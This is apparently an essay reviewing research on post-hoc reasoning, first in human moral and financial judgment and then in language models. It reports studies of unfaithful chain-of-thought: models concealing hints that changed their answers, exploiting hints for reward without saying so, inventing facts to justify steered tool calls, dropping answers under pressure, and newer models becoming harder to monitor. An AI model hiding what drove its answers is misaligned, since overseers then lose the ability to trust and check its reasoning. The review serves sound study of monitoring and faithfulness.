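Asking people for a quick answer might also commit them to it, which would make changing an answer look rarer than it is in ordinary thinking. But final accuracy was similar to that in studies where people answer only once, so any such effect was probably small.

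### First and final answers to moral dilemmas

This design can test a prediction of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment. According to the theory, people who consider pushing one person to his death to save five feel an emotional aversion to doing it. They should need deliberation to overcome that aversion and reach the utilitarian answer.

Bago and De Neys tested this prediction in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Across four studies, people first answered dilemmas under time pressure and mental load, then again with unlimited time. When people ended with the utilitarian answer, they had already given it at first more than 70% of the time. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys report evidence that people who reject the utilitarian answer also grasp the utilitarian side of a dilemma intuitively, even while doing a demanding task.

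Deliberation can make people less utilitarian, the opposite of what Greene predicted. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgments among 119 people fell from 52.9% when they answered intuitively to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion. These are net figures, so at least 9% of judgments changed after deliberation, and more if some people moved the other way.

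Like the story of Julie and Mark, these dilemmas have no agreed answer, so when someone says "push" twice, we know only that they didn't change their mind. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* proposes that low confidence can lead people either to justify a moral intuition or to reconstruct the arguments until they find a more satisfying conclusion. Someone who says "push" twice could have done either.

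A single answer of "push" is also hard to interpret. Gawronski and Beer have argued that a judgment counts as utilitarian only if it responds to consequences, which researchers can establish only by varying them. A person who would push the man whether it saved five people or nobody is not weighing lives. Bago and De Neys's results show that people can give the utilitarian answer quickly, but not that they can do the utilitarian calculation quickly.

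### Greene's reply

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene agrees that neither answer reliably comes first and that both occur to people quickly. But he still thinks that two distinct processes produce them.

His main evidence comes from patients with brain damage. He cites Koenigs and colleagues' finding that patients with ventromedial damage are more utilitarian than other people. By contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagining events, are far more likely to reject the sacrifice. Damage to part of the amygdala has a similar effect. These opposite effects would be surprising if a single process produced both verdicts.

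Greene describes the difference with terms from the study of learning. A "model-free" response attaches a value directly to an act because of past experience, so pushing someone feels wrong. A "model-based" response judges an act by predicting its results and how good or bad they would be. When the choice is five lives against one, this judgment may take hardly any time. Greene adds that people don't realize how much the feeling depends on whether the act is pushing someone or throwing a switch, and that they find this influence hard to defend.

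Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, support Joshua Greene's link between reasoning and utilitarian answers. Response times fit his original theory less well. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reviews a study in which the slowest answers were refusals in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, a result the theory did not obviously explain.

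Greene's revised theory, in which both answers are available at once, may well be right about where they come from. But it no longer includes the claim that people have to deliberate to find the utilitarian answer, which would have made deliberation a corrective. Greene still says that further processing has to decide between the answers, but studies of brain damage don't settle whether that processing weighs them fairly or defends the stronger one.

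### Telling people to think

Another way to study deliberation is to tell some people to think and others to trust their intuition. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski did this with moral dilemmas in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices*, the study behind Kara-Yakoubian's report. Participants judged 48 dilemmas that varied the good and bad consequences of an act and whether a moral norm encouraged or discouraged it. This let the researchers measure separately how much verdicts depended on norms and on consequences.

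In all three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, participants who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms than those who relied on intuition. They were more sensitive to consequences only in the second experiment. Longer thinking didn't consistently explain the greater sensitivity to norms. In the third experiment, people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons showed no similar increase.

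If thinking about reasons had only defended people's gut verdicts, both groups should have given much the same verdicts. They didn't, so at least some of the time people were doing something other than rationalizing their first verdict. It is harder to say what, because the researchers didn't control which reasons people considered. People looking for reasons may drift toward verdicts they can easily explain, and a rule like "Do not lie" is easy to put into words. Being more sensitive to norms also doesn't necessarily make people's verdicts more accurate.

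Accuracy is easier to judge in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026). Forst and Glöckner gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. Four experts predicted how each stock would do, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. In one problem, an expert who was right 87% of the time favored stock A, two who were right 76% and 60% of the time favored B, and the fourth liked both. If the experts' errors are independent, A is the better choice, even though more experts favored B. The odds supporting A are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and those supporting B are (0.76/0.24) × (0.60/0.40), or about 4.8.

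Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and another to reflect and take their time. The intuitive group took an average of 5.6 seconds per choice and the deliberate group took 9.2. Choices agreed with the calculated probabilities 87% of the time in the intuitive group and 91% in the deliberate group, so the deliberate group made almost a third fewer errors.

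People who deliberated did not seem to switch to a different method. Forst and Glöckner compared several models of how people combine the experts' predictions about stocks, using choices, decision times and confidence together. Some models were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks. The best-fitting model for 59% of participants was a network in which experts and stocks influence each other until the network settles into a coherent state. The mix of methods didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and the network predicted choices slightly better when people deliberated.

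This matters for rationalization because the evidence and the emerging answer influence each other in such a network. As one stock starts to look better, the experts who favor it gain weight, which makes it look better still. Forst and Glöckner cite other research in which people reevaluate the evidence while they are still deciding. People can therefore tend to fit the evidence to an emerging answer and still make better choices, at least when they can see all the evidence and extra time lets them catch a misreading.

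The experiment did not record first answers, so it can't show whether the deliberate group corrected more errors or made fewer to begin with. Forst and Glöckner also caution that other tasks, especially ones that people work through step by step, may involve different processes. The bat-and-ball problem could be one of these, since a person who starts with 10 cents has to add the two prices to find the mistake.

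## Whether a language model's written reasoning comes after its answer

In a two-response experiment, psychologists rely on a deadline to reveal someone's first answer. Researchers can examine a language model more directly by deleting part of its chain of thought, planting a mistake in it, or measuring activity inside the network before it writes anything. If the answer is already settled before the reasoning is written, the reasoning is post hoc, though it may still be sound, like Ben's equation for the bat and ball.

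### Hidden cues and damaged reasoning

Two studies from 2023 introduced most of the methods. In one, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought argued for those answers without mentioning the cues.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. On grade-school science questions, the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning was probably post-hoc. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

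Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2% of everyone has at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model followed the altered reasoning to 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of returning to the right answer.

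The model's answers generally depended most on its written reasoning where that reasoning improved accuracy. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without it. On a test of logic, however, the answers depended heavily on the chain of thought even though it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### The same answer to opposite questions

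Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem with ordinary prompts instead of artificial cues and planted mistakes. They asked models a question such as "Is X south of Y?" and, in a separate conversation, the same question with X and Y swapped.

In one pair of questions, about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash's standard of argument changed to fit its answer. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the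 first and 63% of the time to the second.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general bias toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Claude's rate was slightly higher with a much longer budget, when it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

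These rates are low, although the criteria were strict and the questions had factual answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also say they have not established whether the answer or the reasons came first. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and its answer might then actually be based on incorrect ones. They think post-hoc rationalization is more likely, partly because models kept their facts the same for one version of a question and changed them for the other.

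### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also published in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, and the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

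Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the classification method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A reader who sees only the model's short visible answer, and not its private chain of thought, is less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the private chains, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that 11.8% of the answers that followed a misleading hint had no acknowledgment in either place. If the charity's director received only the three polished paragraphs, most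 such influences would be invisible.

A chain that omits a hint may still have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends this view with examples such as the question of whether one can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, a model wrote that the coin would sink or get stuck, and answered no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes. The hint seems to have changed the steps, and the steps lead to the answer. A reader could learn from them what the model's case rested on. But the steps changed because the recommended answer changed, which is what makes them suspect as a check on it. (Most coins do float on mercury, because it is so dense, a reason that neither chain gives.)

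*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse experiment of inserting fragments into a model's private reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because his name "has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". The fragments influenced the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them. So written reasoning can influence an answer even when the model's later account of that answer is wrong.

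Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning also tend to occur under different conditions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without a chain of thought mostly when the model already strongly favored one answer, while unfaithfulness alone was more common when its preference was weak. An answer that stays the same is therefore a poor indicator that the explanation is misleading.

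### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

A language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers record the activations at one moment for hundreds of questions, note the model's final answer to each, and find a weight for every number so that the weighted sum separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers. They then test the probe on new questions. If it can predict the final answer from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning, those activations already contained information about the answer.

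Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built about the simplest probe possible. They averaged the activations for each answer and took the difference:

w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no")

The more closely a new activation aligns with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

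The table averages their results over five small models, none of them a reasoning model.

| Task | Probe's AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.91 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
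| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.75 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped the models most relative to what the probe could read. It did almost perfectly on social behavior, the task closest to the charity's question, and reasoning did not help the models there. On that task, these models seem to have largely settled on a verdict before they wrote their reasons.

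Reasoning models might differ, since their training rewards them for deliberating well. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before either model wrote any reasoning, probes decoded its decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of questions. The probes became less reliable early in the reasoning and then recovered, as if the decision had briefly become unsettled. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

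### Pushing the answer from inside

A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To find out whether the direction it found has any influence, both teams "steered" the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations x as the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is toward "yes" or "no".

Cox and colleagues pushed models toward the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly. One model had correctly called a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, it called the sentence plausible and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed accurate but the conclusion did not follow from it. Equally strong pushes in unrelated directions changed fewer answers.

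In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, a user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the experimenters pushed it toward using tools, it reasoned that the user wanted the song, that the function set the volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the questions. Steering GLM-Z1-9B toward using tools produced the highest figure. Steering the same model away from tools on the other set of questions changed only about 10% of decisions, at every strength the researchers tried. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

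Two other language models then judged how the reasoning had changed in response. On one set of questions, the judges agreed on a description in 58 of the cases where a push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those 58, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. When pushed away from tools, the model more often hesitated at length and talked itself out of the call. For example, when asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether the search required the name of the state, then asked for more details.

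These chains look very much like rationalization, but the experiments did more than change the model's first verdict. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, which might sway a model that could have overcome a single bad first verdict. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the steering also continued while the model gave its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning altogether. On the one reasoning model they tested, a probe had some success in reading the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

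### Answers borrowed from a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) came closer to the director's test of changing the first verdict. They gave three models the same questions with and without a hint, so they could tell which answers the hint had changed. They call the result motivated reasoning, although it doesn't require the models to want a particular answer.

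One of their three kinds of hint put an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. The charity's system gives its slow stage almost exactly this task. This hint worked better than the other two, which cited an expert or marked an option as correct in the formatting of the question. In Young's study, models also acknowledged this "consistency" type of hint least often, at 35.5%. Hints changed answers to common-sense questions more often than answers to algebra problems, where a model can check its work.

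Mirtaheri and Belkin then excluded every chain that mentioned its hint and trained probes on the rest. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well short of certainty. Simpler, linear probes did worse.

It is harder to tell whether a model followed the hint or would have chosen the same option anyway. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. The comparison shows how little a weak reader could learn from the text, though a stronger one might have noticed more.

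In one illustration, a probe could identify with 99% accuracy which option an expert's hint had named at the start of the chain. Accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle and rose again to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But probes could recover the hint at the end even when the model had rejected it, so a model may also be returning to the hint to compare it with the alternatives.

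### Easy questions and hard ones

The best evidence that written reasoning often helps produce the answer comes from two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how the models' answers developed through the chain of thought. At each point, they read the activations with a probe, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

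On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the model began and never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

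On graduate-level science questions, all three measures started near chance and rose together. To compare the two sets, the researchers calculated the difference in how the probe's and the text reader's accuracy grew over the chain, where zero would mean that they improved in step. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS still reached some hard answers before its text showed them. On the same recall questions, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached their answers later in the chain than the full model did, presumably because they had memorized fewer of the answers.

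Chains of thought also contain moments where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. These were about twice as common in chains where the probe's confidence was not high throughout (45 per 1,000 steps) as in chains where it was (20 per 1,000), which suggests that they are not all for show. In one chain about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence was 90% for an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading changed to the right answer.

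The general pattern is less clear than that example. Boppana and colleagues checked whether backtracking occurred close to jumps in the probe's reading and got mixed results that varied with the model, the questions and the definition of "close". Backtracking in the text is therefore a sign that the answer was unsettled, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changed.

### Why an early reading doesn't make the reasoning idle

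A probe can predict a model's answer even if the model has not yet reached it. It may be detecting, in part, features of the question that indicate where the reasoning will lead. Similarly, a teacher who sees an addition problem may know which pupils will get it right, but the pupils still have to add. Cox and colleagues think their probes found general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a stored answer to each question.

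In their own results, probes predicted the answers to the sports questions with an average AUC of 0.91, but reasoning still raised accuracy by nine percentage points. A probe can predict most answers correctly even when the written reasoning changes the others, and those may be the more important cases.

Misleading reasoning can easily change a model's early answer, even when that answer is easy to predict. When Cox and colleagues deleted the chain of thought, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced the chain with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, a task where the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly.

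Finally, as in the two-response experiments, an answer that starts right and stays right doesn't show what the same reasoning would have done with a wrong one. Deleting the text can't show this, and neither can a probe, because it only measures what happened.

### Explaining a choice that was swapped or left to chance

The photograph trick that Hall and colleagues adapted for moral opinions also works on language models, though in a weaker form. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) began by trying it on people. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials they then had to justify the one they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

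Wu next had 15 language models make such choices and give their reasons, then told each that it had made the opposite choice. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 had dismissed one response as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred that response, the model described it as focused, clear and relevant. Such reversals were unusual. Nine of the 15 models accepted the wrong choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the people because their original answer was still in the conversation.

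When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its choice was still in the text. Six models detected nearly every swap with or without their earlier reasoning. Models were also easier to fool when their first preference had been weak.

Noticing a swap didn't mean a model would stick to its choice, though. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice and pressed the model to change it. The median model did so 91.4% of the time. An advisory system could therefore report its first verdict accurately and still drop it as soon as the director sounded displeased.

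Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used the fact that language models usually pick each token partly at random. He had two models "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model's internal state was also the same across runs, and no run could contain a choice that differed from the others. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

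Shkolnikov then picked an option at random and added it to the conversation. The models favored that option about 99% of the time, and their explanations matched it. Because the runs differed only by chance, those explanations couldn't be the reason for the choice. When he instead supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the models repeated that reason rather than producing a new one, as they did when the text contained none. But picking an arbitrary number has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have abandoned a wrong choice.

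Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons the way the donor's letter tests the charity's system. Models answered questions by choosing among short profiles, then said what was missing from one they had ruled out. One model rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall*, saying its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010 and asked again, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence.

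Across three models with four options each, adding the fact that the model said was missing changed more choices than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (an odds ratio of 3.57). But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the first three had six options. With six options, an irrelevant sentence drew more choices when added to the profile the model had criticized than when added to one it hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. So some stated reasons affect the choice, but a reader can't assume that any particular one does.

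### Models released in late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are small or more than a year old. For the newest models, the main evidence is what their developers disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. Monitorability is how well a reader can catch problems by reading the chain of thought. It depends on faithfulness and on whether the model needs to write down its reasoning.

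OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that it can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said the model's chain of thought remained legible and informative.

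Earlier experiments suggest that as models improve, their written reasoning will more often come after they have settled on an answer. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, and Boppana and colleagues found that a larger model settled its answers sooner. More questions are easy for a better model, and on easy questions the written reasoning tends to come after the model has settled on an answer. This doesn't mean that better models scrutinize hard questions less.

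Outsiders can't yet measure how far this has gone. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things, including scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests. Each of the five has been reported by at least one of the three companies, but no company has reported them all, and their methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Outsiders would need these models' raw chains of thought to repeat the hint experiments on them, and access to the networks themselves to repeat the probe experiments.

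## Whether language models correct their own first answers

A model that settles on a wrong answer early can still check the answer and correct it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new outside information and rechecks its answer either because it is told to or unprompted. Most studies of it use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a model corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

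### Early gains that depended on the answer key

By 2023 several teams had reported that language models improved their answers by criticizing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two prominent results depended on the answer key. In those experiments the model answered, reviewed its answer and tried again, and the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore got another try only when it was wrong, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

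With this help, GPT-3.5 raised its score on a test of common sense from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. But each question has only five options, so a model that guessed at random among those not yet ruled out would fix half of its errors in two rounds and reach about 88%.

Huang and colleagues then withheld the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

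| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2, common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

These losses are not a sign of rationalization, because GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers to fall from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it did change an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Its ratio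 of fixes to spoiled answers was therefore far below the break-even ratio that deliberation must exceed to improve on an accurate first verdict.

Some apparent gains from reviewing occurred because the request to review contained instructions missing from the original request. On a constrained writing task, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8 before reviewing and 75.1 after.

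*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separated finding a mistake from fixing it. The researchers collected 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 model and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one chain, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five language models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 53% of the time. Asking the models to check each step separately helped them locate mistakes but also led them to report more mistakes in chains that had none.

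When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was, its accuracy improved on all five of their tasks, so the weak point was noticing the error. GPT-4 also overlooked mistakes in reasoning chains written by PaLM 2, and a bias toward its own answers can't explain that.

### The same mistake from a user and from the model

A model might also miss a mistake that it is able to recognize. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting identical mistakes in the user's message and in the model's own reply. When the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, a model replies that this isn't correct. When the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets it continue, the model ends its reply there.

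Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake) / (accuracy after a user's mistake)

On school mathematics problems, 14 non-reasoning models averaged 88.1% right answers when the mistake was the user's and 18.3% when it was their own. The blind spot is the proportional drop between the two rates, which for these averages is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Over all three of Tsui's problem sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

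The same model corrects this mistake when a user makes it, so ignorance can't explain this gap. But the model in the example didn't defend its answer of 3 either, because it stopped writing before it began to deliberate.

A second experiment supports that reading. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake and let the models continue. The blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, and accuracy on the school problems rose to 79.6%. If these models only rationalized, they would have followed "Wait" with a defense of the mistake. However, people usually write "Wait" just before correcting themselves, so it isn't a neutral prompt. Every problem in the benchmark also contains a mistake, so the gains don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as GPT-3.5 did when asked to review its work.

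Tsui traces the blind spot to training on polished answers, which rarely show a writer noticing an error halfway through. In typical collections of example answers for ordinary models, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170.

The model's internal activity also differs depending on whether a mistake is its own or someone else's. Tsui subtracted the average difference in activations between these two conditions while a small Llama model processed its own mistake. The model's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while changes of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activations along the direction Tsui used, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to start a correction.

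These mistakes were all planted, and natural ones gave a different result. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so at least that share were errors they could have recognized in their own work but didn't. The models may have been unable to recognize the rest no matter who made them, which fits what Tyen and colleagues found. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to mistakes a model is able to recognize, and doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use.

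### Showing a model its own answer

Tsui's experiment changed both the mistake's apparent author and its place in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied the author more directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model then received advice from a fictitious second language model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. It could see its first answer in half the trials, while "xx" replaced that answer in the rest.

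Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden from it and 13.1% when the answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden but about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favor an option because one has chosen it.

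The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma then departed from that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So Gemma wasn't anchoring on whatever answer it was shown. Trouche and colleagues saw a similar effect when they passed off people's own arguments as someone else's.

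Gemma also did more than copy its first answers. When asked to pick the even number out of two, it always answered correctly. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it rejected that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real, correct answers. A first answer evidently influences the model less when the model can easily check it.

Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in 25.3, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses 16.8. By Bayes' rule, confidence in 25.3 should fall to

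(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by 2.6 times the correct amount on average. A drop that large would take it to about 37% here, and it would switch. Even advice that was no better than a coin toss changed most answers in which Gemma had less than 77% confidence.

The same model can therefore keep its first answer too often when nobody objects and abandon it too often when somebody does, as did the models Wu pressed to change their choices. Gemma replied with a single letter, without reasons, so this experiment shows that a first answer can influence the next one without any reasoning. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible to it.

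### Confirming and correcting in reasoning models

Reasoning models review their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the same wrong answer returns, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

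More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer already given, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The tokens after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Some of this text mostly repeats itself. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing "wait" at points where the word had a low probability. This shortened the reasoning chains by 8% to 19%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues focus mainly on reflections that needlessly affirm correct steps, but in one chain they print, the model affirms a mistake. The problem is to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together.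 After some double-checking, the model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The two blocks of books can only go in two orders, so the correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

### How many wrong answers survive

The share of corrective reflections was low partly because most first candidates were right and needed no correction. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and states six candidates for each, one initially and five in later reflections, for 500 reflections in total. If its first candidate is wrong on five problems and it fixes each one at the first opportunity, it corrects all of its errors, but only 1% of its reflections are corrective.

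A better measure is the share of wrong first candidates that end up right. Kang and colleagues don't report it directly, but their accuracy figures give a net version, which subtracts any right answers that the model spoiled:

net share fixed = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100 − first accuracy)

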